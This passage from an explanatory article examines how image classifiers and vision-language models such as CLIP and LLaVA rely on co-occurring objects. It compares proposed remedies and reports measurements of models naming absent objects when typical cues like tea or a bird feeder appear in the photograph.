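Each column uses the same test photographs, so the uneven counts don't affect comparisons within it. Both remedies improve results for objects without their usual partner, and split features barely lower them when the partner is present. But the whole gain from split features comes from six pairs of sports equipment with a person, including skis, skateboards and baseball gloves. The other 14 categories lose 0.2 points on average. For cups without a dining table, average precision falls from 33.0 to 27.4.

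Separate maps do better on cups alone, raising the score to 35.4, but they lower the score for cups with a table from 68.1 to 63.0. So neither remedy improves the score for cups in both settings. Split features also failed to help when Kim and colleagues applied them to animal attributes, where the score for attributes without their usual partner fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

The row with the partner's label removed gives the most direct evidence about what causes the association. This test removes the partner's label from completely labeled photographs, so a photograph of skis and a skier no longer has the label "person". If unlabeled partners were the main cause of the association, networks should get worse at recognizing skis alone. Instead, the score for objects alone rises slightly in both teams' results. The test is mild, because the networks had already trained on complete labels and only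 20 pairs lost a label. Still, the results give no sign that labeling the partner keeps a network from relying on it.

### Associations learned from captions

Captions differ from single labels in that they can name several objects, and from complete labels in that they leave many out. OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures and their captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and compares every picture with every caption:

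- probability of caption j for picture i = e^(x_i · t_j / T) / (sum of e^(x_i · t_k / T) over all captions k)

Here x_i is the embedding of picture i and t_j is the embedding of caption j. The dot multiplies them number by number and adds up the results, and T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best match. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each picture's own caption, and a matching term is low when it assigns a high probability to each caption's own picture. Anything in a picture that helps the model pick out its caption therefore lowers the loss. If the caption mentions only a teapot and the rest of the batch is about dogs and cars, the cups in the picture also help the model pick out the caption.

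Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether such pairings affect what CLIP recognises. They counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and measured how strongly each pair is associated by the logarithm of its lift. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each showing one object from an ImageNet class and one from outside those classes, and CLIP had to choose the ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest lift than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was nearly as large for the largest version of CLIP (13.4 points) as for the smallest (14.8 points).

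An image generator may draw unusual pairs less convincingly, so Qu and Xie also edited real photographs. They pasted a picture of a second object, at most 10% of the photograph's size, at a random place in ImageNet validation photographs. The gap between pairs with high and low lift was 10 points. This experiment is close to the test that would settle the question for cups and teapots. Every photograph has a pasted patch, so the unnatural edges can't easily explain the difference, and the second object has no class that CLIP could correctly name. Resemblance could still explain the difference for some pairs.

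Training CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on other such photographs from 10 points to 1, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. CLIP had learned to handle pasted patches while still depending on familiar pairs in general.

Caption training does seem to weaken a model's tendency to name the object given by the ImageNet-1k label. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) scored models on new labels for 625 ImageNet-1k classes, accepting any valid label. GPT-4o's accuracy was 6.0 points higher than on the original labels, and that of two versions of SigLIP 2 was 3.0 and 3.5 points higher, whereas EVA-02's was 0.1 points lower. The gains could arise because weaker models have more room to improve when extra answers are accepted. But on multi-label photographs whose original label the annotators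 rejected, GPT-4o gave a valid answer more often than EVA-02 (37.7% against 30.8%), much as GPT-5.4 did in the full relabelling.

### How CLIP represents several objects

CLIP represents the less prominent objects in a picture weakly, so its recognition of them depends more on their surroundings. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) maps the areas of a picture that CLIP uses for different words. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the area for "cat" also covers part of the dog. In pictures dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, CLIP hardly locates the person beside it. The paper attributes this to CLIP encoding the most striking object together with its context, which suits the task of matching a whole picture to a caption. These few pictures can't show how common the behaviour is.

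Measurements on larger numbers of objects give similar results. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) finds that a picture's embedding moves further from the name of each object as more objects are added. Beyond six to eight objects, the picture is about as far from the name of an object it contains as random noise is. The embeddings still contain some information about individual objects, however. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple classifiers to read the attributes of individual objects from the embeddings of computer-drawn scenes. Their accuracy fell from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with many, which is still well above chance.

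Whether a caption mentions an object also seems to affect how well the model represents it. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) compares objects that a model mentioned in its own caption with objects that it left out. A classifier given the model's summary of the whole picture identified the mentioned objects every time and the omitted ones 87% of the time. The omitted objects may have been smaller, so the caption may not be the cause.

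Word order affects how these models read captions. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) added the sentence "This is a photo." up to five times before detailed captions, then used the captions to search for their pictures. The extra sentences add no information but push the useful words further back, and the search results got worse for every model tested, including SigLIP 2. If captions usually begin with the main object, a cup mentioned at the end would contribute less to training than the teapot at the start. This is only an inference, because the experiment measures how trained models read text, not how their image encoders learned.

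### Reporting an object that isn't there

Many language models that accept images use an image encoder trained on captions. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models report an absent object when something that usually accompanies it is in the image.

For each object, GPT-4 suggested 32 things that often appear with it, and further questions removed unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each remaining cue. Hosseini and colleagues took the highest and lowest 100 photographs (50 for GPT-4o-mini) and asked each model, in three different wordings, whether the object was there. For absent objects, they calculated

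- gap = (share of "yes" answers with the cue) − (share of "yes" answers without it)

According to COCO's annotations, none of these photographs contains the object. They all come from the same broad group of categories as the object. The table gives the cue with the largest gap for "cup", and the average rates of "yes" answers over nearly all COCO categories, using the strongest cue for each category.

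| Model | Strongest cue for "cup" | Gap for "cup", in points | Average "yes" with cue | Average "yes" without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | tea | 35.3 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | fruit | 64.0 | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | tea | 33.7 | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | tea | 25.0 | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | tea | 22.7 | 11.2% | 1.4% |

The figures for cups probably include many correct answers, because tea is nearly always in a container and annotators may have missed the cup in some photographs of tea. Hosseini and colleagues excluded keyboards, dining tables and sports balls because COCO often leaves them unannotated, but they kept cups. Choosing the largest gap among many cues also favours chance results and annotation errors, although a comparison with random rankings indicates that chance alone doesn't produce gaps this large.

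Another of their experiments avoids part of the problem of missing annotations. It starts from photographs with an annotated cup and deletes the parts of the input that cover the cup. Tea is still the strongest cue for two of the three models tested, with gaps of 23.8 points for Llama 3.2 and 23.7 for LLaVA 1.6. For Qwen2-VL the strongest cue is a window, with a gap of only 8.3 points. The deleted area may reveal the cup's outline, but that is true of photographs both with and without tea. Even so, when a photograph shows tea and part of it is missing, it is reasonable to guess that there is a cup. The bird feeder is a better example of a misleading cue, since a feeder can easily have no birds at it. It raised LLaVA's rate of "yes" answers about birds by 18.3 points, and ImageNet classifiers also mistook it for a hummingbird.

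The models also miss objects more often when the usual cues are absent. Across the COCO categories, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when their strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For cups, the strongest cue was a biscuit, and recognition was 32 points lower without one. Size may explain part of this gap, because a cup photographed with a biscuit is probably closer to the camera than one in the background of a living room.

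Newer models don't consistently do better. Qwen 3.5, from 2026, has the lowest rate of false reports on COCO. On 100 ImageNet classes, however, it had the highest rate of the five models, reporting objects that weren't there in 18.8% of photographs with the strongest cue. GPT-5, which Hosseini and colleagues tested on 15 classes, recognised a gymnast's horizontal bar 22.7 percentage points more often when a foam pit was in view.

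Instructions in words reduced false reports but also made the model miss more objects. When LLaVA was told to describe the picture before answering, its false reports in the presence of a cue fell from 12.5% to 5.6%, but its recognition of objects without their cues fell from 85.2% to 72.0%, because it had become less likely to answer "yes" in general. Simple classifiers trained on an image encoder's features also recognised objects less well without the usual cues, by about 6 points on average, so the language part of these models can't be the only source of the associations.

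### When a partner object is useful evidence

Singh and colleagues point out that people also use context, especially when an object is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle. A network can be less accurate without it. In their results with separate maps, average precision for spoons beside a bowl fell from 42.7 to 35.9, perhaps because a spoon is small and often half covered by food, and the bowl helps to identify it.

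Seeing one object should change a classifier's estimate of another most when the other is hard to recognize. Suppose a grey blur on a desk is, from its appearance alone, equally likely to be a computer mouse or something else. If a keyboard is nine times as common beside a mouse as beside the alternatives, seeing a keyboard raises the odds of a mouse to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If the mouse is clearly visible and the odds are already 999 to 1, the keyboard only raises the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the desk is clearly empty and the odds are 1 to 999, the keyboard raises them to 9 to 999, which is still a probability below 1%.

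An association used in this way helps with unclear objects and does little harm with clear ones. It becomes harmful when the objects no longer tend to appear together. In a shop that displays keyboards without mice, a nearby keyboard doesn't help identify the blur, but the network would still give "mouse" a probability of 90% and would be right only half the time.

The association also does harm when the network hasn't learned to recognise the object well enough to identify it from a clear view alone. With 2,180 training photographs of skis on people and 29 of skis alone, training does little to teach a network what skis look like by themselves. It may then miss a pair leaning against a wall in full view, or report skis under a skier who has taken them off. More photographs of skis alone would help, and the network could still use the skier as evidence.

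The right balance depends on which photographs the network will have to classify. Singh and colleagues gave ten times the weight to photographs of objects without their usual partners, which raised the score on those photographs by 5.9 points and lowered the score on photographs of objects with their partners by 5.4. This would make a network worse at sorting holiday pictures, where nearly all skis have a skier. It would help a program that has to spot a skateboard lying in the road, because the photographs that matter most for that task are the ones without a rider.
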